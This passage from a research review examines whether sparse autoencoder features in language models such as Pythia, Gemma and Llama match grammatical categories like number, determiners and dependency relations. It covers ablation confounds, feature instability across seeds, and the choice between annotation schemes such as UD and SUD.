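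A related feature explains some of the model's errors. When the main subject is plural, the feature is active on the subject and on the tokens of the relative clause. This helps Pythia choose a plural verb after the clause, but can cause errors inside the clause, where the verb may have a singular subject. Removing the feature at the end of phrases such as "The boys that the mother" made singular verbs, which are correct there, more likely. The feature's response to plural subjects also fits the finding that a plural main subject disrupts agreement with a singular noun more than a singular main subject disrupts agreement with a plural noun.

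The search for the relation between subject and verb was less successful. The plural features in the table belong to the initial word vectors, so they can't distinguish "keys" as a subject from "keys" as an object. The model has to make this distinction when attention moves information from the right noun to the position before the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a subject feature in the vectors that control attention, and tested one attention head that carried 56% of the effect from a plural noun feature to a plural verb feature. Ablation reduced that effect by more than half for 11.0% of the 1,024 features in this head's SAE, compared with 11.6% of random directions. The SAE features were therefore no better than random directions at locating the subject relation, although number features were easy to find.

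Their work also gives a reason to check fast estimates of a feature's effect. A search based on gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change, found only one of three important plural features inside relative clauses. The other two had strong effects when the researchers made the full swap. In Gemma and Llama, the estimates missed important features in the initial word vectors, so the researchers had to test every feature in those SAEs directly.

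### Strength, massive activations and single words

The effect of removing features can depend as much on how far the activation vector changes as on which features are removed. Hardy and Padó's random control matched the number of features, but not how strongly they fired. If the chosen features usually fired more strongly than the random ones, removing them would have changed the vector more. This could explain part of the chosen features' success on the criterion for bad sentences, which almost any group of features passed in some models.

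Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, examined how to make such comparisons fair. They swapped fixed groups of 6 or 12 features between sentences that differ in the subject's number. They calculated the features' strengths both with the SAE's normal encoder and with a separate optimisation that uses the same feature directions. They then rescaled the optimised version to match the encoder version in either the total change to the activation vectors or the change in the model's next-token predictions. They measured the latter with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

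In 304 new tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder version switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" in 175 cases. When the other version changed the vectors by the same total amount, 11 of these switches disappeared and one new switch appeared. When it changed the predictions by the same amount, its results matched the encoder version's in every case. The two versions' effects on the model's scores, before conversion to probabilities, differed by an average of 0.18 when the vector changes were matched and 0.02 when the prediction changes were matched.

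Matching predictions is not always better. In 24 tests with "himself" and "herself", the two versions agreed most closely when Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the change at each token separately. In the tests of grammatical agreement, results also differed in only 12 of 304 cases, so the choice of method probably matters most when a feature only just changes the model's answer. Still, these differences are a reason to state what was held equal in any comparison between two groups of features.

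Massive activations can cause a different error. These are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variation along one direction. TopK SAEs tend to rebuild this direction from several features that also point in other directions, with the unwanted parts cancelling out.

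Suppose the vector is 100*u*, where *u* is the dominant direction and *e* is another direction at right angles to it. An SAE could rebuild it from two features, each with a strength of 62.5:

$$62.5\,(0.8u + 0.6e) + 62.5\,(0.8u - 0.6e) = 100u$$

Setting the second feature to zero leaves 50*u* + 37.5*e*. This adds a large *e* component that the original vector did not have, and the resulting damage could make the feature look essential. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the parts outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing whole features.

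In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no close match in another SAE trained on the same activations. Among 50 random features, about 27 had no match. To test whether this matters for grammar, Delisle and Tan chose five of the 50 highest-ranked features and swapped their strengths between sentences with singular and plural subjects. A swap succeeded if it reversed the preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, but not when only another noun changed. They then repeated the test after excluding features partly aligned with the dominant direction:

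| Model | Original ranking | After excluding aligned features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64–65% | 64–65% |

Researchers who rank features by overall ablation damage could therefore miss a model's useful agreement features and conclude that it has none. This problem probably affects Hardy and Padó's results less, because they ranked features by the difference between two similar sentences, where activations common to both should largely cancel.

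A strong ablation effect also doesn't show that a feature is grammatical. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that respond to one word or its variants. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE, this lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength. The average drop was 0.22 for features tied to function words and 0.06 for those tied to common nouns. A lexical feature for "the" can pass a causal test without representing determiners as a class.

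Cho and colleagues looked at places where the feature was already active and measured the model's score for the same word coming next. But "the" rarely follows "the", so a lower score there is weak evidence about how the model uses determiners in a sentence. A more relevant test would measure whether ablating the feature makes a noun less likely after "the", and also after "a" and "every".

The type of SAE also matters. Ablating a feature left the word's rank close to its original value for 96% to 98% of the features in public SAEs for Llama models, but for only 62% to 71% in those for two Gemma 2 models. Differences between the language models could explain part of this gap, but two types of SAE on the same Gemma models also gave different results. Ablating a single determiner feature may have no visible effect if other features compensate for it, even when the model depends on the whole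 group.

### Neurons as an alternative to features

Even a successful intervention doesn't show that SAE features are the right units, since other units might explain the same behaviour equally well. *RelP* (2025) reports that about 100 SAE features account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while roughly 1,500 neurons are needed to explain half of it. This seems to favour SAE features by a wide margin.

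Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a different conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Each layer has a component that transforms one token at a time. It expands the token's vector into many intermediate numbers, then combines them into a shorter output. Earlier studies usually treated the output numbers as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the intermediate ones. This made the groups of neurons needed for agreement about 100 times smaller.

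They chose units on 300 sentence pairs for each of four constructions and tested them on 40 new pairs. Let *m* be the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb. They measured the faithfulness of a group *C* by replacing all other units with their average values:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(∅) is the result when all units have their average values. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 with all units at their averages and 3.6 with only the group intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They measured completeness by setting the units in the group to their average values and leaving the rest intact. Unlike faithfulness, completeness should be close to zero, because little of the behaviour should remain without the group.

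With a better method for estimating each unit's influence, about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, about as well as a similar number of SAE features. The small number of features in an agreement circuit is therefore not good evidence that an SAE has found the model's own grammatical units. The result doesn't show that neurons match grammar any better, because Arora and colleagues tested how well the neurons control the verb, not whether each one fires on plural nouns or subjects across a treebank. A neuron may also have other functions in other sentences.

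A direct comparison would measure precision and recall on plural nouns for the neurons and features with the largest effects on agreement. If the features matched plural nouns better while having a similar effect on agreement, that would be a clear advantage of the SAE.

### Following agreement through training

Researchers can also study when a grammatical feature appears during a model's training. SAEs trained separately on different stages are hard to compare because each learns its own features. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for the activation vectors from several stages, while letting each feature's strength and direction differ between stages.

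*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders with 16,384 features to follow subject-verb agreement in the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three models with about a billion parameters each. The models complement each other because Pythia has many saved versions from early in training, OLMo trained for longer, and BLOOM learned from text in many languages. The paper uses minimal pairs from BLiMP and two other collections to connect the features to agreement at each stage of training.

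Massive activations may complicate this approach. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important features reappeared in another training run. The share rose to between 83% and 93% when they left out the dominant direction. Without this correction, a feature might seem to emerge or disappear partly because of variation between training runs.

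*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies agreement across a prepositional phrase in Pythia-1B and in ten separately trained versions of Pythia-410M. Comparing the ten versions makes it possible to tell whether a development is regular or an accident of one training run. The study also tests whether the circuits work in sentences with relative clauses, which should help show whether they handle agreement in general or only in one sentence pattern.

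An SAE's reconstruction error doesn't reliably show when grammar emerges. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that their SAEs explained about as much of the variation in an untrained Pythia-70M as in the trained model. To find out when a model starts using a plural feature for agreement, researchers would have to repeat the swaps at each stage of training and see when changing the feature first affects the verb. If the feature fires on plural nouns well before then, the model would have represented number before it used the feature for agreement.

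## Whether a mismatch counts against the features or the categories

Suppose a careful comparison finds no feature that matches determiners. The SAE may have missed a category that the model has, or the category may not be a real unit. A third possibility is that there was no good reason to expect a single matching feature.

### The case against the features

The argument against the features has three premises and a conclusion:

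1. The model represents the category.
2. A good decomposition of the model's activations would have one feature for it.
3. The SAE has no such feature.
4. The SAE is therefore a poor decomposition.

Swapping a single plural feature can change the verb, which is good evidence that models represent grammatical number. The evidence for determiners is weaker. A probe can identify them, but it might also succeed on a model that has only separate information about "the", "a" and "this". An SAE without a determiner feature would describe such a model correctly.

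The second premise holds only if activations have one correct set of parts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend this idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features. They prove that if these occur in enough different combinations, a smaller dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They illustrate this with an invented word, "sidewalktree", which saves space in a vocabulary, but describing a tree without a sidewalk then takes a second word to cancel the "sidewalk" half.

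The theory implies that a larger SAE should keep the most common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. If the same is true of vectors for single tokens, a determiner feature should survive as dictionaries grow, because determiners are very common in English text.

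They also suggest that splitting may be temporary. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for inputs beginning with "a" fired on 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24%, because a narrower feature had taken over. The match with "a" improved again in much larger dictionaries. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, so an overly strict limit may have caused it.

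Even if there is one correct set of features, it might not include "determiner". The atomic features might be narrower properties, such as being definite or introducing a noun. An SAE also can't separate two properties that always occur together, as the tag DET and the relation "det" nearly do.

### Different seeds, different features

The third premise depends on which SAE one examines. A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. By this standard, two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,072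 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One fired on definite articles and other words common in legal text, and its label scored 0.91 in a detection test. The closest feature in the other SAE had a label about punctuation and short connecting words. But a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", reappeared almost unchanged. A treebank comparison that uses only one SAE could therefore miss a category by chance.

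Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in almost none. With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

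The amount of training text matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. Here are the results of the four studies together:

| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Seed | 42% |
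| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 5 million or 500 million tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Training text | 26% to 59% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Dictionary size, from 4,096 upwards | About 70% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's rule. Two SAEs can also each have a good feature for the same concept even if most of their features differ, so the low percentages don't mean that every category is unstable. Ghosh and colleagues found that the best single feature for a given concept was about as accurate with little training text as with a lot, although most features had no close match.

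Features for grammar may be more stable than average. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the features. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of the labels for stable features and 4.1% of those for unstable ones. "Substring" was more common in the labels for unstable features (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable ones). Labels for stable features also mentioned syntactic roles and constructions more often. Automated labels can be wrong, but these differences are large. Stability also distinguished the trained GPT-2 from a copy with random weights. Few of the copy's features reappeared, even though many had labels with high scores.

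Even if all three premises are true, the fault may lie with one way of training SAEs rather than with SAEs in general. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of features were stable with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% for TopK at a similar sparsity. However, the L1 version explained less of the variation in the activations (83% against 89%). The argument against the features is strongest for spelling, because Chanin and colleagues found that probes detected a word's first letter better than any SAE feature did, and that the model used this information. There is no comparable case yet for a part of speech.

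### The case against the categories

A mismatch counts less against the features if the category itself is doubtful. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in cross-linguistic studies*, argues that linguists can't equate the categories of different languages, because the criteria for membership differ between languages. In his view, a general term such as "adjective" is a comparative concept, which linguists create to compare languages. Reiner, in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, replies that such concepts are simply categories that apply across languages.

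William Croft's *Radical Construction Grammar* also questions word classes within a single language. Croft takes constructions as basic and derives word classes from them. English adjectives show why this is plausible. "Main" can come before a noun ("the main reason") but not after "is" ("the reason is main"), while "asleep" can come after "is" but not before a noun. A feature that fired on words that can come before a noun would include "main" and leave out "asleep", so it would match adjectives imperfectly but could match the construction exactly.

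The shared plural features that Brinkmann and colleagues found are consistent with Haspelmath's view. A feature that fires on plural nouns in English, Turkish and Hebrew may track the meaning "more than one", which is the kind of property a comparative concept can use. Such a feature doesn't show that the three languages have the same grammatical category.

Word classes also have unclear boundaries, which linguists call gradience. "Near" takes an object like a preposition, as in "near the cabinet", but has a comparative form like an adjective, as in "nearer the cabinet". Annotators still have to choose a label, and they don't always do so consistently. Christopher Manning argued in 2011 that many of the remaining errors of English taggers were due to wrong or inconsistent labels in the treebank.

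Even where annotators agree, a word's label can depend on the annotation scheme. Bondielli and colleagues found an overlap between adpositions and subordinating conjunctions, which is an error under UD. The Penn tag IN covers both, however, so a feature that fired on "after" in both "after lunch" and "after we ate" would fall entirely within that tag.

### Which trees the probes recover

Dependency relations depend even more on the annotation scheme. UD and Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD) differ on prepositions as well as on the copula, which changes most of the heads in "The keys to the cabinet are old":

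| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | keys |
| keys | old | are |
| to | cabinet | keys |
| the | cabinet | cabinet |
| cabinet | keys | to |
| are | old | none (root) |
| old | none (root) | are |

Only the two determiners have the same head in both schemes. The choice of scheme could change the result for Hanna and Mueller's feature for object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases. The feature fits no single UD relation, but it might match one in SUD, where a noun after a preposition is the preposition's object.

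In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) tested whether UD or SUD fits language models better. They trained structural probes on treebanks of 13 languages, once with UD trees and once with SUD trees. On multilingual BERT's vectors, the probes found the correct head for about 3% more of the words under UD than under SUD at layer 7, and about 4% more when they combined all layers. UD's advantage exceeded 10 percentage points in Italian and Japanese. SUD was ahead in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

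Much of the difference between the UD and SUD results may come from the shape of the trees rather than from a resemblance between BERT's syntax and UD. The longest path from the root down to a word averages 4.2 links in UD and 5.9 in SUD. In the example sentence it is 3 in UD and 4 in SUD. UD's advantage was larger in languages whose trees grew more from UD to SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. Full parsers did about equally well on both, finding the correct head for 89.9% of words under UD and 89.6% under SUD. The probes may therefore do worse on taller trees, whichever analysis is closer to BERT's own.

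### Distinctions that Universal Dependencies leaves out

A model may also make distinctions that neither scheme includes. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) looked for one that comes from Minimalism, the framework Noam Chomsky developed in the 1990s. According to this framework, a speaker's grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases, and later operations have little access to a completed phase.

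They trained structural probes on UD trees and applied them to questions with three types of embedded clause, using 13 left-to-right models. The table compares the probe's distances with those in the first question:

| Question | From embedded subject to its verb | From "what" to embedded subject |
|---|---|---|
| "What did she see him eat?" | Baseline | Baseline |
| "What did she expect him to eat?" | Longer in all 13 models | Longer in 10 models |
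| "What did she think he ate?" | Shorter in all 13 models | Longer in all 13 models |

In their analysis, each pair of words is separated by the same number of UD links in all three questions, so a probe that measured only those links should find no differences. With an automatic parser, the distance between subject and verb was also the same in 98.8% of the items. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance in the second question, but not the shorter one in the third.

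Chen and Chin's explanation is that words in the same completed phase have more similar representations. This goes beyond phase theory, which describes grammatical operations, not vectors. The explanation also depends on the assumption that a shared phase increases similarity more than a phase boundary reduces it, because in the third question a boundary separates the subject from the verb while a larger phase contains both.

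Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Chen and Chin mention a different analysis, in which "him" depends on "expect" instead of "eat". If the treebank used to train the probes treats "expect him to eat" and "see him eat" this way, "him" and "eat" are two links apart. "He" and "ate" are only one link apart, so a UD probe should find a shorter distance in the third question. But this analysis can't explain the distances from "what", because it would put "what" and "he" closer together in the third question, and all 13 models had them further apart.

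In a second experiment, Chen and Chin replaced the vector of the main verb, such as "expect", with the vector of a verb that takes another type of clause. The words of the question stayed the same, but in 8 of the 13 models both distances changed in the predicted directions. The vectors therefore seem to reflect the type of clause that a verb introduces. It is still unknown whether the models use this difference when they predict words.

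An SAE could have one feature for subjects of finite clauses and another for subjects of infinitives. Each would have low recall for subjects in general, because UD would use one label for two kinds of subject that the model represents separately.

### What human categories are good for

Researchers had a similar dispute over part-of-speech induction. The standard scores treated a treebank's tags as correct, so a program could lose points for finding a sensible class that the treebank lacked. For example, a program might put "Monday" and "Tuesday" in their own cluster. The Penn Treebank tags both as proper nouns, so one-to-one accuracy would count the cluster as an error if another cluster already had that tag. But the names of days behave differently from other proper nouns, since people say "on Monday" but not "on Mary" in the same sense. Some researchers therefore preferred to test whether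 clusters helped with another task, such as parsing.

But not every set of units is as good as the traditional one. Grammatical categories are useful because they generalise to new words. Someone who hears "a blick" for the first time can infer that "two blicks", "this blick" and "the blick is old" are also possible. They couldn't infer this from a list of features for individual words.

Suppose a language has 20,000 nouns and 10 grammatical patterns that apply to all of them. Learning every combination separately means learning 200,000 facts. With a noun category, a learner needs 20,010 facts, one for each word that belongs to the category and one for each pattern, and a new noun adds one fact instead of ten.

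If a model uses new nouns correctly, it must have some way of treating them like old ones. This is a good reply to the claim that word classes are only a convention, but it doesn't show that the model's class has the same boundaries as UD's NOUN, or that the model needs one class instead of several overlapping ones.

### Categories as groups or shared roles

A third view is that both the features and the categories may be sound, and the mistake was to expect one feature per category. Bondielli and colleagues describe parts of speech as groups of features, and Zhang and McCoy showed how a role such as subject could be common to many features that each look specific to one word.

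Several features could together identify determiners, even if each also fired on something else. One might fire on words that introduce a noun, another on definite words and a third on words that require a plural, such as "these". A group with one feature each for "the", "a" and "this" would be different, although it could have the same coverage.

The research on seeds gives this view some support. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappear individually, but that those from different SAEs occupy much the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

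$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, no features match, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

To check that this can happen in training, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself much more reliably.

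But this is only indirect evidence about grammar. The unstable features in GPT-2 were mostly for word fragments and punctuation, while the features with grammatical labels tended to be stable. The space the unstable features shared was also far too large to correspond to one part of speech. By a measure of effective dimension, they filled 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500.

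The group view also risks being impossible to refute. With more than 100,000 features to choose from, researchers can always find some group that covers determiners. The view therefore needs limits. It would be false for determiners if any of the following turned out to be true:

- One feature fires on nearly all determiners and almost nothing else, including determiners that played no part in choosing it. The group would then be unnecessary.
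- A group chosen with "the", "a" and "this" stays at zero on "every" and "each". It would then be a list of words.
- Random features that fire equally often cover determiners just as well.
- Ablating the whole group affects what the model predicts after "the" but not after other determiners.

### Evidence that would separate the positions

Four tests could help to decide between the three positions:

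| Test | If the SAE is at fault | If the category is at fault | If the category is a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the errors | Clear cases, such as "the" | Cases where annotators disagree | Clear cases for single features, few for the group |
| Other seeds and dictionary sizes | Some SAEs have a matching feature | No SAE has one | Single features vary, but the group covers the same tokens |
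| Invented words | A probe on the activations generalises, but no feature does | Features generalise to a different class | The group generalises better than any one feature |
| Rival annotation scheme | No scheme matches much better | Another scheme matches clearly better | Groups match better than single features in every scheme |

The first test needs a record of disagreement between annotators, which most treebanks lack because they publish one final label per word. The Penn Treebank gives some words more than one tag, and those words would be a start. Suppose that annotators disagree on 3% of the tokens in a sample and that a feature makes 200 errors on it. If the errors were unrelated to disagreement, about 6 of them would fall on disputed tokens. If 80 did, the category's unclear border would explain many of the errors. Absorption would instead produce many errors on words that annotators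 find easy, such as "the".

For the second test, researchers should compare which tokens the features fire on as well as the features' directions. Two determiner features could fire on the same words but have different directions because each is mixed with a different second property.

Invented words need some care, since a feature that fires on "blick" in "the blick" might fire on any word after "the". It would be better to introduce the word first, as in "A blick is a small bird", and then begin a new sentence with "Blicks". No earlier word in that sentence marks it as a noun, so a feature that fires there must depend on the preceding text or on the ending "-s". Using the word as a verb, as in "she blicks", would help to rule out the ending. The tokenizer will probably split the word, so researchers should measure the feature at the word's last piece.

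A comparison of schemes should focus on the words they label differently, because the other words can't show which scheme fits better. The schemes should also have about the same number of labels, since a longer list gives each feature more chances to match by luck. Hanna and Mueller's feature for objects and nouns in prepositional phrases would be a good place to start. If it fires on "cabinet" in "to the cabinet" as reliably as on direct objects, the choice of scheme would explain at least part of its apparent mismatch with UD.
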